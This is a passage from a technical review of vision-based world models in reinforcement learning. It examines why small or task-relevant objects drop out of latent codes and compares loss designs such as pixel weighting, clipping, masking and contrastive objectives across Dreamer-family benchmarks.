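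During training, however, the ball now contributes 100 times less to the average loss, so a network may need far longer to learn such a rare object, even if the code has room for it. If an object is missing from a robot's reconstructions, the reason could therefore be that the robot seldom saw it during training. Collecting more images of the object would be a simple test, and wouldn't require changing the loss or the size of the code.

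## Control experiments that vary object size or background

If a ball is missing from a reconstructed image, it may have been too small, too rare in training, or merely left out by the decoder. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing an object's size or background and measuring how well an agent performs. Most of these experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks in which the agent sees only images and can score up to 1,000 points per episode. They measure task performance rather than the contents of the latent code, so a low score may have causes other than a missing object.

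### Object vanishing in the first Dreamer

In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) introduced the term "object vanishing" for the first version of Dreamer's failure to reconstruct small or thin objects in the right place. They blame the weak training signal that such objects give the encoder through the pixel loss.

They also built Dreaming, a version without a decoder. Its contrastive loss matches each latent state to its own image. A linear model also predicts the state a few steps ahead, and the loss compares these predictions with later images. Before each comparison, the method crops a random 64 by 64 window from a 72 by 72 pixel image.

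The table shows mean scores and standard deviations over four training runs of ten episodes each. Training lasted about 500,000 steps, or 100,000 for Cup-catch.

| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming | Dreaming without cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-easy (larger target) | 947 ± 145 | 905 ± 210 | – |
| Reacher-hard (smaller target) | 8 ± 33 | 868 ± 272 | 11 ± 32 |
| Finger-turn-easy (larger target) | 689 ± 394 | 661 ± 394 | – |
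| Finger-turn-hard (smaller target) | 264 ± 368 | 752 ± 325 | 114 ± 283 |
| Cup-catch | 698 ± 350 | 925 ± 48 | 866 ± 133 |
| Connector-insert | 169 ± 348 | 629 ± 391 | – |
| Pendulum-swingup | 432 ± 408 | 811 ± 98 | – |
| Walker-walk | 955 ± 19 | 469 | – |

The two Reacher tasks are nearly a controlled test of object size. In both, a two-link arm must bring its tip to a target, and only the target's size differs. Dreamer almost solves the easy version but scores near zero on the hard one, while Dreaming does about equally well on both.

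But a smaller target is also harder to hit. *MuDreamer* reports that an arm moving at random scores 52.6 on the easy version and 7.4 on the hard one, so an untrained agent gets about a seventh as much reward. Dreaming's success shows that an agent can learn from rewards this rare, but their rarity may still be part of Dreamer's difficulty, along with the target's appearance.

The spreads are large, and there are only four training runs. Reacher-hard is by far the strongest of these results. If all of the variation came from differences between runs, the gap on Reacher-hard would be about six times its standard error, compared with only 1.8 times on Connector-insert and 1.3 times on Cup-catch.

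The Reacher-hard result is also the one that the cropping test complicates most, because removing the decoder was not enough to produce it. Without random cropping, Dreaming scored 11, no better than Dreamer, even though it still had no decoder or pixel loss. Replacing its linear predictor with Dreamer's nonlinear one lowered the full model's score to 232. A simpler contrastive version of Dreamer, with neither the cropping nor the linear predictor, scored 115.

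The missing comparison is Dreamer with both its decoder and random cropping. DrQ and RAD, which use cropping but have no world model, scored 616 and 783 on Reacher-hard, which suggests that cropping accounts for much of Dreaming's lead there. They scored only 270 and 303 on Finger-turn-hard, so cropping doesn't explain all of Dreaming's results. On Cup-catch, Dreaming kept most of its score without cropping, so the case against the pixel loss is a little stronger there.

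Later results show that an agent can keep its decoder and pixel loss and still do much better with small targets. After a million steps, DreamerV3 scores 499 on Reacher-hard and 811 on Finger-turn-hard, slightly more than its 788 on Finger-turn-easy. DreamerV3 differs from the first Dreamer in many ways, and these runs were twice as long, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

### Shrinking the objects: DMC-Subtle

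Morihira and colleagues built DMC-Subtle, a benchmark of five Control Suite tasks in which they shrank the important objects to a few pixels.

| Task | What the agent must do | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | Swing a ball on a string into a cup | Ball size and string width cut to 1/12 |
| Cartpole Swingup | Swing up a pole on a cart and balance it | Pole width cut to 1/20 |
| Point Mass | Move a small mass to the centre | Mass cut to 1/6, goal marker removed |
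| Reacher | Bring the tip of an arm to a target | Target cut to 1/3 |
| Finger Turn | Spin a two-link finger to touch a target | Target cut to 1/2 |

If these fractions refer to diameter, leaving out the Reacher target adds 1/9 as much to a pixel loss as before, and leaving out the ball adds 1/144 as much.

The agent they propose, R2-Dreamer, has DreamerV3's structure but no decoder. Its encoder turns each image into an embedding e, and a linear layer tries to predict that embedding from the latent state. Call the prediction k. The method scales every number in e and k to mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch, computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between the i-th number in k and the j-th in e, and minimizes

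Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.0005 · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term makes each prediction follow its own target, and the second penalises numbers that repeat one another. Because of the scaling, a number that responds only to a tiny ball counts as much as one that responds to the whole arm, whereas a pixel loss would give the arm more weight. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that any number will respond to the ball.

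Morihira and colleagues trained each agent five times. Their scores are plotted but not tabulated, and the plots show R2-Dreamer well ahead of DreamerV3 on DMC-Subtle and about level with it on average over 20 standard Control Suite tasks. These results suggest that DreamerV3 has particular trouble with small objects. R2-Dreamer's success also shows that the shrunken objects are still detectable in the input images.

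R2-Dreamer also beats agents that have no decoder, including DreamerPro, which learns by assigning differently shifted copies of an image to the same cluster; TD-MPC2, which plans in latent codes; and DrQ-v2, which has no world model. These agents' weaker results suggest that the pixel loss is not the only reason an agent can fail to represent a small object.

Their image shifts may be part of the reason. When Morihira and colleagues added random shifts to R2-Dreamer, its DMC-Subtle scores fell significantly, while its scores on the standard tasks rose slightly. They argue that shifting can discard or distort small but important details. This seems to contradict Okada and Taniguchi's results, in which random cropping restored performance on Reacher-hard. Perhaps, without cropping, Dreaming's contrastive loss is so easy that the network can satisfy it while ignoring the target. R2-Dreamer's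 loss already spreads information over many numbers, so shifts may mostly add uncertainty about position.

The comparison with DreamerV3 changes more than the loss. R2-Dreamer runs on its team's own PyTorch code, while the DreamerV3 results come from the original JAX code. Each task also has only one reduced size, so the experiment can't show whether DreamerV3 falls further behind as an object shrinks. If the region that earns a reward shrinks with the target, as in Reacher-hard, a smaller target requires more precise control as well as being harder to see.

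Morihira and colleagues covered small parts of the first frame in Reacher and measured how much each agent's choice of action changed, which gives some evidence of what the agents respond to. R2-Dreamer's actions depended mainly on the area around the target, while the other agents' actions depended on more diffuse areas. The pictures of these results come from two starting positions, so they serve more as an illustration of the difference than as a measurement of it.

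The concern that large, irrelevant regions take up latent capacity doesn't fit DMC-Subtle well, because its backgrounds don't change and so take up none. In Reacher, the only large moving object is the arm, which the agent needs to know about anyway. The arm's two joint angles shouldn't fill a code of 160 bits per frame.

The information penalty cannot explain a missing Reacher target either. The target stays in one place for a whole episode. Even if it covered a single pixel, at a contrast of 0.5 in all three colours, leaving it out would add 0.375 nats to DreamerV3's loss in each frame, or 24 nats over a training sequence of 64 frames. Encoding one of 4,096 positions once, and then remembering it, adds a penalty of only 0.83, so the code with the lowest loss would include the target. Okada and Taniguchi's explanation, that the training signal is too weak to learn from, therefore fits DMC-Subtle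 better than a shortage of latent capacity does. Training DreamerV3 for much longer would be a simple test.

The Atari games Pong and Breakout help test whether latent codes keep small objects, because each game depends on a small ball. *MuDreamer* compares DreamerV3 with a similar agent that has no decoder, after 400,000 steps of training. Both agents scored 18 in Pong, where the human reference score is 15. In Breakout, DreamerV3 scored 31 and the other agent 34, against a human score of 30. DreamerV3 could hardly play this well if its codes of real frames omitted the ball. The ball could still vanish from long predictions, as Lu and colleagues observed in Pong.

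### When the floor matters

Dreamer scored 955 and Dreaming scored 469 on the Walker-walk task, in which a two-legged robot has to walk at a given speed. Dreaming also did worse than Dreamer on two other tasks, in which a robot runs or hops in two dimensions.

Okada and Taniguchi attribute this to the camera, which follows the robot and keeps it in the middle of the picture. The agent therefore can't tell the robot's speed from its position in the image and has to infer it from the floor moving past. A pixel loss gives the floor a lot of weight because the floor is large and its pattern moves. Dreaming's contrastive loss may give the floor almost none, since the robot's posture alone is usually enough to tell one image from another.

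To look at the codes, Okada and Taniguchi trained a separate decoder that had no effect on the encoder. Its images of the running cheetah lacked the checkered floor, which they call another kind of object vanishing. The floor is part of the background but critical to the task, so a method that discards backgrounds can remove something the agent needs.

Removing the decoder doesn't necessarily cause the loss of the floor. The MuDreamer agent scores 950 on Walker-walk against DreamerV3's 956, and 873 on Cheetah-run against 729. With DreamerV3's usual weights on the information penalty, however, MuDreamer's decoded pictures sometimes showed the floor as a plain surface. *MuDreamer* classes the floor's details as unnecessary, whereas Okada and Taniguchi consider them the main source of information about speed. Neither paper used a probe to test whether the codes contained the speed, which the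 memory state might also derive from the robot's past actions.

### Static backgrounds and moving ones

MuDreamer replaces the pixel loss with two other predictions. It uses the latent state to predict the value (the total future reward the agent can expect), and it uses the current image and the previous state to predict which action the agent just took. It also predicts the immediate reward, as DreamerV3 does.

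On 20 Control Suite tasks with their normal backgrounds, DreamerV3 averages 740 points and MuDreamer 785. MuDreamer's largest gains are on two tasks with a four-legged robot that fills much of the picture. On the walking task, it scores 860 against DreamerV3's 353. MuDreamer also does better on Reacher-hard, but it does slightly worse on Cup-catch and clearly worse on a task with a thin pole and rare rewards. These results don't suggest that the pixel loss is especially bad for small objects.

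The experimenters also replaced the background behind the robot with real video of people driving cars, using different clips for training and evaluation. DreamerV3's average score fell to 84, compared with 48 for random actions, and MuDreamer's fell to 517. Two other decoder-free agents, DreamerPro and TPC, averaged 445 and 373. Each average covers 20 tasks, with three training runs per task.

A moving background can displace even a large object from the latent code. With a video in the background, DreamerV3's score on Walker-walk dropped from 956 to 165, although the walker's body is one of the biggest things in the image. DreamerV3's decoded images reproduced details of the video but lost the body. Images decoded from MuDreamer's codes showed the body against a blurred or plain background. DreamerV3's failure is what one would expect if the reconstruction loss ranks features by how much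 error they remove.

The Reacher scores show how target size and background combine.

| Agent | Larger target, normal background | Smaller target, normal background | Larger target, video | Smaller target, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 899 | 499 | 154 | 11 |
| MuDreamer | 907 | 733 | 914 | 14 |

A video background does not hurt MuDreamer when the target is larger, but MuDreamer fails completely when the target is small. DreamerPro and TPC also fail with a small target and a video background, scoring 9 and 7. MuDreamer probably fails because it learns what to encode from rewards and values, and an untrained arm very rarely reaches the small target. On a normal background, the agent may find the target by following the few things that move, a cue that is lost when the background moves too.

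DreamerV3's collapse cannot all be attributed to latent capacity. The evaluation clips were new, so its encoder could have captured the robot well on the training clips and failed on unfamiliar ones. MuDreamer also differs from DreamerV3 in its normalization layers and in the weights on its information penalty. Its ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, show that these differences matter with normal backgrounds. MuDreamer's average fell from 785 to 690 without the new normalization, to 601 with DreamerV3's penalty weights, and to 505 without the value and action predictions. There are no such tests with video backgrounds, where the large gap appears.

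*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) isolates the loss better. It compares three agents that share the same kind of latent dynamics model and the same method of choosing actions, and differ only in how the model learns its codes. The first is the original Dreamer. The second, InfoMax, uses the current state and the next actions to pick out later image patches from among patches of other images. The third predicts the code that a slowly updated copy of its encoder computes for a future image, without comparing it with wrong answers.

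Li trained each agent three times on three tasks (spinning an object with a finger, running as a cheetah and walking) with three backgrounds. With the normal background, all three agents ended up about equal. With coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, InfoMax matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks, with the clearest gap on the cheetah. With full-colour natural video, InfoMax was far ahead on all three tasks. Li presents these results as learning curves rather than in a table.

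Removing the decoder and its pixel loss was again not enough for the agent with the slowly updated encoder, which stayed near its starting performance once the balls appeared. Li suggests that it could reduce its loss by encoding the balls' movement instead of the robot's.

InfoMax's advantage also doesn't come simply from weighting small areas more heavily, because its loss averages over patches and a large background still supplies most of the terms. But each term only requires the model to recognise the right patch. Once a rough description of the video is enough for that, further detail barely lowers the loss, whereas a pixel loss keeps falling as the picture gets more exact. This difference could explain the result, though Li doesn't test it. The experiments are small, use an older version of Dreamer and don't vary the size of any object.

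### Backgrounds that are predictable but useless

In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) designed a background that a world model can learn perfectly but that is of no use to the agent. It is a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. There are 2,500 grids, one for each combination of 625 time steps and four ranges of the agent's last action, so the time step and the last action determine which grid appears. They compare the background to a person's own shadow, which is complex but follows from the person's movements.

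They compared this background with the normal one and with a video of 2,000 grey frames. The scores are means and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task and agent | Normal | Video | Predictable grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, DreamerV3 | 521 ± 136 | 244 ± 81 | 158 ± 46 |
| Cheetah, DreamerPro | 908 ± 2 | 179 ± 24 | 40 ± 9 |
| Cheetah, DrQ-v2 | 736 ± 17 | 364 ± 61 | 565 ± 36 |
| Hopper, DreamerV3 | 867 ± 16 | 174 ± 161 | 5 ± 4 |
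| Hopper, DreamerPro | 890 ± 11 | 562 ± 103 | 4 ± 1 |
| Hopper, DrQ-v2 | 753 ± 207 | 781 ± 110 | 210 ± 354 |

DreamerV3 reconstructed the grids very well, but it blurred the cheetah or even replaced it with background. One example was missing the hind leg, which the cheetah needs for pushing off. DreamerPro did even worse on both tasks relative to its normal scores, although it doesn't reconstruct pixels. DrQ-v2, which has no world model to fill with useless predictions, did far better on the cheetah task. We can conclude little from its hopper score, because the spread is larger than the mean.

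The most informative test kept the same grids but chose one at random at every step. DreamerV3 then learned to control the robot effectively. The number of background pixels and the variety of colours were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the failure, which happened because the model could predict the grids.

Limited capacity in the latent code is unlikely to explain this result, although the result appears to support the idea that a world model gives priority to predictable things. Identifying one of 2,500 grids takes 11.3 bits, and DreamerV3's code can hold 160. The penalty for encoding the grid is almost zero when the grids are predictable and about 0.8 nats when they are random. Leaving the grid out adds around 500 nats to the loss if the colours cover the whole range evenly. The best code would therefore include the grid whether it is predictable or random.

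The difference must then come from training or from limits on the networks. To predict the grids, the model has to learn which of 2,500 pictures follows each time and action, and this may take up network weights and training that it could have used for the cheetah. Hutson and colleagues refer to the capacity of the world model, which is broader than the capacity of its code. For the random version, they show only a learning curve, so it isn't clear whether DreamerV3 learned the grids at all.

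One of their additional tests also points away from the pixel loss as the sole cause. They left DreamerV3's pixel loss unchanged but trained its image encoder to hide the agent's previous action, which the model already receives separately. The cheetah's score with predictable grids rose from 158 to 324. (Their full method also reweights the pixel loss.)

The video results differ from those in *MuDreamer*, where DreamerV3 scored only 94 with the cheetah and 3 with the standing hopper. Hutson and colleagues used a single set of 2,000 frames, while *MuDreamer* evaluated on new clips, so unfamiliar backgrounds may account for part of the larger drop in *MuDreamer*.

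### Failures that remain without a pixel loss

If the pixel loss is the main cause of missing objects, changing only that loss should make them much rarer. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) ran DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro in one codebase, with 12 million parameters and five training runs each. Using one codebase removes the difference in code that weakens the DMC-Subtle comparison. The agents performed about equally on 20 standard Control Suite tasks.

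They also tested the agents in DMLab Rooms, four tasks in which the agent moves through 3D rooms and has to remember what it has seen. To inspect the latent states, they froze them and trained decoders on them. In their examples, an important object appeared in one decoded frame and faded from later ones, although the scene hadn't changed. This happened with DreamerV3 and also with R2-Dreamer, which did very well on tiny objects.

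Bredis and colleagues attribute the fading to losses that compare a latent state only with the image from the same moment. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, predicts the encoder's output for the next image. It kept the objects in view and scored much higher in the rooms. When they changed its target back to the current image, still without a decoder, it lost nearly all of this advantage. In these tasks, the prediction target mattered more than whether the model reconstructed pixels. They leave open whether such an agent can match reconstruction where fine visual detail matters.

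Reconstruction has also been hard to replace. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which announces another decoder-free Dreamer, notes that earlier decoder-free versions consistently did worse on challenging benchmarks. The gains on DMC-Subtle and with video backgrounds were measured on tasks chosen to be difficult for a pixel loss.

Robot data show a similar mixture of failures. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compares world models whose encoders were trained for reconstruction with models whose encoders were trained to capture meaning. In the generated videos, both kinds preserved the fixed parts of the scene but invented details that mattered for handling objects. Models with reconstruction encoders tended to get objects wrong, such as a white basket or a green towel. Those with semantic encoders more often got the geometry wrong, for instance by not opening a drawer far enough. A second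 network generates the videos from the codes, so some of these errors may have arisen after encoding.

A model that predicts codes instead of pixels can also lose track of an object when most of the image is still. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes trying to improve such a model with a larger encoder. After the same number of passes through the data, the error in reading an object's position from the codes was 72 pixels, up from 15 with the smaller encoder, and the planner succeeded in only about 3% of trials. The larger encoder may simply have needed more training.

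## Changes to the loss as tests of the explanation

Removing the decoder from a world model changes much more than how the loss weights pixels, so a narrower test keeps the decoder and changes only the weight of each pixel or the image the decoder has to produce. If an encoder omits a small ball because the ball adds little to the loss, increasing the ball's contribution should make the encoder represent it, even with the same network and latent space.

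If giving the ball more weight in the loss led the model to reconstruct it, two explanations would still be possible. The added weight can increase the ball's share of a limited code. It also strengthens the training signal, which could help even if the code already had room for the ball.

### Ignoring small errors

One change removes pixels from the loss once the network predicts them well. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, used it to train SimPLe, an agent that learns Atari games by practising inside a video model. The model predicts the next frame from the last four frames and the player's action. If ℓ is the loss on one pixel, training minimizes

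max(ℓ, C)

where C is a constant. Any loss below C counts as C, so improving that pixel further has no effect. For squared error, Kaiser and colleagues set C to 10, which corresponds to an error of about three grey levels out of 256. In another version, the model gives a probability for each possible pixel value, and a pixel stops counting once the right value has a probability above 97%.

"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" reports that clipping the loss was crucial, judging by how well the models predicted rewards and whether agents could learn inside them. The paper conjectures that large areas of background produce strong gradients even when the model is only fine-tuning them, and that clipping weakens these gradients so training can concentrate on small but important areas such as the ball in Pong.

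The example of the 12-pixel ball and the unsteady lamp shows how this could work. The ball differs from the table by about 128 grey levels, so clipping at three levels hardly affects its 3.0 units of error. The lamp shifts every pixel by about 13 levels, so it contributes to the loss until two bits about the brightness reduce the typical error to about three levels. After that, clipping removes most of its contribution. Without clipping, a third bit about the lamp reduces the loss by 0.48 units, more than the ball's 0.25 per bit. With clipping, that third bit reduces the loss very little, and by less than a bit about the ball does.

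SimPLe's network has skip connections, which carry detail from the encoder's layers directly to the decoder, so the ball's position doesn't have to fit through a narrow code. If clipping the loss helped the model draw the ball, it probably did so by strengthening the training signal rather than by freeing latent capacity.

Olson and colleagues applied the same clipping to their Space Invaders autoencoder, which does have a narrow code, with 16 numbers. Their threshold ignores errors of up to two levels. On a full Atari frame of 210 by 160 colour pixels, an error of two levels everywhere adds up to 6.2 units, slightly more than the 6.0 units from leaving out an eight-pixel bullet at a contrast of 0.5. Clipping removes the background error but keeps the error from the missing bullet.

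The bullets still appeared in the decoded images, but this doesn't prove that the 16 numbers contain their positions. The decoder also receives the agent's action probabilities, and another part of the training pushes the encoder to remove information about the agent's choice of action. A bullet overhead affects that choice, so some information about the bullet may reach the decoder through the action probabilities.

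Clipping requires a threshold but no list of important objects. It works only if the important objects differ from their surroundings by more than the threshold. If the threshold were above two brightness levels, a ball two levels brighter than the table would have no effect on the loss.

### Weighting pixels

A more direct change gives each pixel i its own weight wᵢ:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

In the example, leaving out the lamp adds 10.24 units to the loss and leaving out the ball adds 3.0, so a weight of 10.24/3.0, or about 3.4, on the ball's pixels makes the two equal. The lamp's first two bits still come before the ball. The ball's position takes 12 bits, so the weight raises its reduction in loss from 0.25 to about 0.84 units per bit, which is more than the lamp's third bit gives (0.48) but less than its second (1.92). Matching the lamp's first bit would take a weight of a little over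 30. A small weight has more effect against an information penalty. In the nonlinear VAE with β = 1, a weight of 3.4 means that the best code leaves out the ball starting at a decoder noise of 0.78 instead of 0.42.

As a side effect, very large weights can tint the whole table with the ball's colour. If the code doesn't contain the ball's position, the decoder's best output for each pixel is an average of the table's and ball's colours in which the ball counts w times. At a weight of about 340, the decoder would produce a table whose colour is halfway between the two.

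Weighted errors also appear in work on safety checks for camera-controlled machines. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, trained a network to draw the camera image that belongs to a given physical state, such as the position of a cart and the angle of its pole. One version of their loss gives dark pixels a higher weight, because most objects of interest in their images are darker than the background. They also add a term for the behaviour of a trained controller:

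L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖²

Here N is the number of pixels and C(x) is the action the controller takes given image x. An error in the reconstructed image affects the second term only if it changes the action.

Comparing the results with those at λ = 0 shows the effect of the control term. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, adding the term cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018. The deviation of simulated trajectories from real ones fell from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of states, while the pixel error rose slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029. On a pole-balancing task, adding the term cut the error in the action by almost two thirds and left the pixel error unchanged, but the simulated trajectories got no closer to the real ones.

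This network has no image encoder and receives the physical state directly, so a shortage of latent capacity can't explain its errors. Training on pixel error alone still left mistakes that changed the controller's actions, which suggests that a pixel loss can give too little weight to important details even when the decoder has all the information it needs. The comparison isolates the effect of the control term, not that of the pixel weights, and it requires a controller that already works.

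### Masking the target

Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, changed the picture that the decoder has to produce. Their agent, Segmentation Dreamer, is a DreamerV3 whose encoder still receives the whole image. The decoder has to reproduce a version in which everything outside a mask is black:

L = Σᵢ (mᵢxᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The mask value mᵢ is 1 for pixels that belong to the robot or to objects relevant to the task, and 0 elsewhere. With a mask around the ball in the example, the lamp adds only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03 units to the loss, because only the ball's 12 pixels count. If the ball is 0.5 brighter than black, its share of the total rises from 23% to 99%.

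The black background is essential because, if the loss ignored everything outside the mask, a decoder could paint every pixel in the ball's colour and have almost no error, without any information about the ball's position.

Kim and colleagues tested Segmentation Dreamer on six control tasks with videos of driving cars in the background. DreamerV3 failed on all of them. On most tasks, Segmentation Dreamer with exact masks from the simulator performed about as well as DreamerV3 does with normal backgrounds. Its input still contained the video and it used DreamerV3's default settings, so the network was able to encode the robot all along. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction target caused DreamerV3's failure, though the masked target also makes the future easier to predict.

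One exception was the running cheetah, where Segmentation Dreamer did worse than DreamerV3 with a normal background. The mask covered the cheetah's body but not the ground, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the agent needed the ground to tell when the feet touch it. Okada and Taniguchi's agent also lost information about the floor and did badly on a similar task.

A real camera doesn't supply exact masks as a simulator can, so Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned general-purpose segmentation models, which outline objects in images, on one to ten labelled examples. These models sometimes miss a leg, which leaves a black gap in the target. To reduce the effect of these errors, a second decoder predicts the mask from the latent state. If this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model doesn't, the loss skips that pixel.

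The second decoder does not affect the training of the latent state, so skipping the disputed pixels is the only change to the world model's training signal. The table shows mean scores and standard errors over four training runs, with a segmentation model given one labelled example.

| Task | Loss counts disputed pixels | Loss skips disputed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 719 ± 62 | 730 ± 75 |
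| Cartpole swing-up, rare rewards | 408 ± 114 | 521 ± 92 |
| Cheetah run | 486 ± 58 | 619 ± 35 |
| Hopper stand | 790 ± 51 | 846 ± 27 |
| Reacher, larger target | 415 ± 50 | 597 ± 97 |
| Walker run | 557 ± 51 | 730 ± 13 |

When the loss counted the disputed pixels, the decoded images reproduced the gaps, and the agent did worse. The differences on cartpole and hopper are within the margin of error, but the difference on walker is more than three times its standard error. This is in effect the test in reverse, because the segmentation model's mistakes remove part of the robot from the target in some frames, and performance falls.

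Most of these results concern the robot's body, which is fairly large. The evidence on small objects comes from six tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. In the learning curves for these tasks, Segmentation Dreamer did better overall than the other agents, and its lead was larger on tasks with small objects, such as pressing the button of a coffee machine. Kim and colleagues also found that a single labelled example was not enough for one segmentation model to outline the small objects in the Reacher task, so the masks can miss small objects too.

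### Letting the model choose where to look

In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tried to avoid hand-made masks. Their model, also based on DreamerV3, divides each 64 by 64 image into 64 cells of 8 by 8 pixels and computes an attention value for each. It multiplies the image by these values before encoding it, and the decoder has to reproduce only the weighted image. If the model attended only to a cell that contained the whole ball, the lamp would add 64 × 0.0025 = 0.16 units to the loss, compared with the ball's 3.0.

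The simplest way to reduce such a loss is to attend to nothing, and a small penalty on the total attention favors this solution further. Islam and Huber prevent it by also training the network to infer the agent's last action from the change between successive images, so the attention has to cover whatever reveals the action.

That task may not help with a ball, because a ball that the robot hasn't touched contains no information about the robot's last action. The model also computes the attention from the previous latent state, before it processes the new image, so if that state omits the ball, it can't indicate where to look for it. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that reveal actions may differ from those that matter for long-term rewards.

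On six tasks with distracting backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490 points against DreamerV3's 397. With normal backgrounds, it averaged 708 against 777 and trailed most on the running walker (474 against 724). On two of the distracting tasks, Islam and Huber went back to making the decoder reproduce the full image. Performance fell, but by less than when they removed the action prediction or the random sampling of the attention. The changed reconstruction target therefore explains only part of the improvement. None of the six tasks depends on a small separate object.

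### Giving objects their own part of the code

A different kind of repair gives each object a separate part of the latent code. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) does this with STORM, a world model similar to DreamerV3 that predicts with a transformer. A person marks the important objects in typically 6 to 12 frames. A pretrained segmentation network then follows the objects through the game and describes each one with a list of 2,048 numbers. The new model, OC-STORM, encodes and reconstructs these lists as well as the image.

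The object lists give the ball more weight in the loss. The image still contributes 12,288 squared errors, but the ball now contributes 2,048 of its own, no matter how few pixels it covers.

The researchers tested the method on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play for training. They divided the games into 13 in which the segmentation network could reliably find all the important objects and 13 in which it couldn't. Scores are percentages, where 0 is the level of random play and 100 is the level of a human player.

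| World model | All games | All objects detectable | Some objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 114 | 148 | 81 |
| STORM with object lists | 135 | 186 | 83 |
| DreamerV3 | 107 | 144 | 69 |
| DreamerV3 with object lists | 119 | 161 | 78 |

For STORM, nearly all of the improvement comes from games with detectable objects, as one would expect if the object lists were responsible. But one game, Krull, accounts for more than half of the average gain, and the median score rose only from 42.5 to 43.8. Without Krull, the games with detectable objects would still gain about 17 points, compared with 3 in the others. For DreamerV3, both groups improved by about 12%, so the pattern is much weaker.

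In Pong, the object lists raised STORM's score from 18 to 21. A model that scores 18 must already track the ball reasonably well, so the lists did not restore a missing ball.

Hollow Knight, a modern game with elaborate moving scenery, is a harder test. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, STORM reconstructs the background accurately but not the player's character or the opponent. After 100,000 training steps, the object lists raised the share of fights won from 5% to 48% against one opponent and from 67% to 100% against another. They made no difference against two others, and against a fifth the share fell from 70% to 55%, although the average score in those fights rose. Even without object lists, STORM won at least two thirds of its fights against four of the six opponents. That would be very unlikely if its latent states always omitted the characters, so their absence from the reconstruction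 may partly reflect a poor decoder.

OC-STORM changes several things at once, and the improvement could come from any of them. The object lists come from the full-resolution frame, while the rest of the model works with 64 by 64 pixels. The lists also rely on a network that had already learned to recognise objects in other videos. Finally, each object adds 64 bits to the code, so the two paddles and ball in Pong add 192 bits to the 160 for the image.

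Marking the important objects did not by itself improve STORM's average score. A variant that received the objects' outlines instead of the lists scored 107% on average, slightly below plain STORM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low resolution, which discards details of the objects, and to noise in the outlines.

Finn and colleagues had restricted the code itself ten years earlier. Their deep spatial autoencoder keeps the squared pixel error but allows the code to contain only positions. The last layer of the encoder produces 16 maps of the image, each of which responds to a particular kind of detail. If a map has the value aᵢⱼ at row i and column j, the encoder computes

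sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ/α) / Σₖₗ exp(aₖₗ/α) and f = (Σᵢⱼ i·sᵢⱼ, Σᵢⱼ j·sᵢⱼ)

The values sᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are largest where the map responds most strongly, and α controls how sharply they concentrate there. The pair f is therefore roughly the position of the strongest response. The code is 16 such points, or 32 numbers. Training also penalises sudden changes in the points' velocities.

The decoder is a single linear layer, so it can only add up 32 fixed patterns and can't draw a sharp object wherever the object is. Even so, the points followed the objects that moved.

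The encoder still used capacity on lighting after the change of format. Finn and colleagues found that some of the points modelled changes in lighting and camera exposure, because this improved the reconstruction. They showed the robot an image of the finished task and discarded the points that the encoder couldn't reliably find in it.

In a test by Finn and colleagues, a robot that used only some of its autoencoder's 16 points pushed a toy block and left it 0.9 cm from the target on average. A robot without vision missed by 4.6 cm. When the controller used all 16 points from the same autoencoder, it became unstable and missed by 30 cm. An ordinary autoencoder, also with a 32-number code, had a lower reconstruction loss (5.29 against 6.01), but its controller also became unstable and missed by 24 cm. The ordinary autoencoder's code may still have contained the block's position in a form the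 controller couldn't use.

### Changing the measure of error

An adversarial loss replaces part of the pixel-by-pixel error with a score from a second network, the discriminator, for how real an image looks. If the discriminator learns that real images always contain a ball, a missing ball could add heavily to the loss, however small the ball is. But the discriminator might not penalize a ball in the wrong place, because the image could look just as real.

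*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2015) tried this on the computer-generated heads with missing ears. The network saw five frames of a rotating head and predicted the sixth. The training loss was the squared error plus 0.0002 times the adversarial loss. The discriminator also saw the earlier frames, so it could in principle detect whether the new frame matched them. The combined loss restored both the ears and the eyes, but some of the realistic faces no longer looked quite like the person in the earlier frames, and a higher weight on the adversarial loss made this worse.

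To check whether the code had changed too, the researchers used linear regression to predict facts about each head from the network's internal state. The figures are the share of variance the regression explained.

| Training | Angle | Rotation speed | Main face shape | Fourth face shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next frame, squared error | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.877 | 0.705 |
| Predict the next frame, squared and adversarial error | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.873 | 0.686 |
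| Reconstruct the last frame, squared error | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.635 |

The adversarial loss greatly changed the pictures but barely changed these measurements, which suggests that it mainly affected how the decoder renders images. However, Lotter and colleagues didn't test for the ears themselves, and they point out that squared error already captures the overall shape of a face well.

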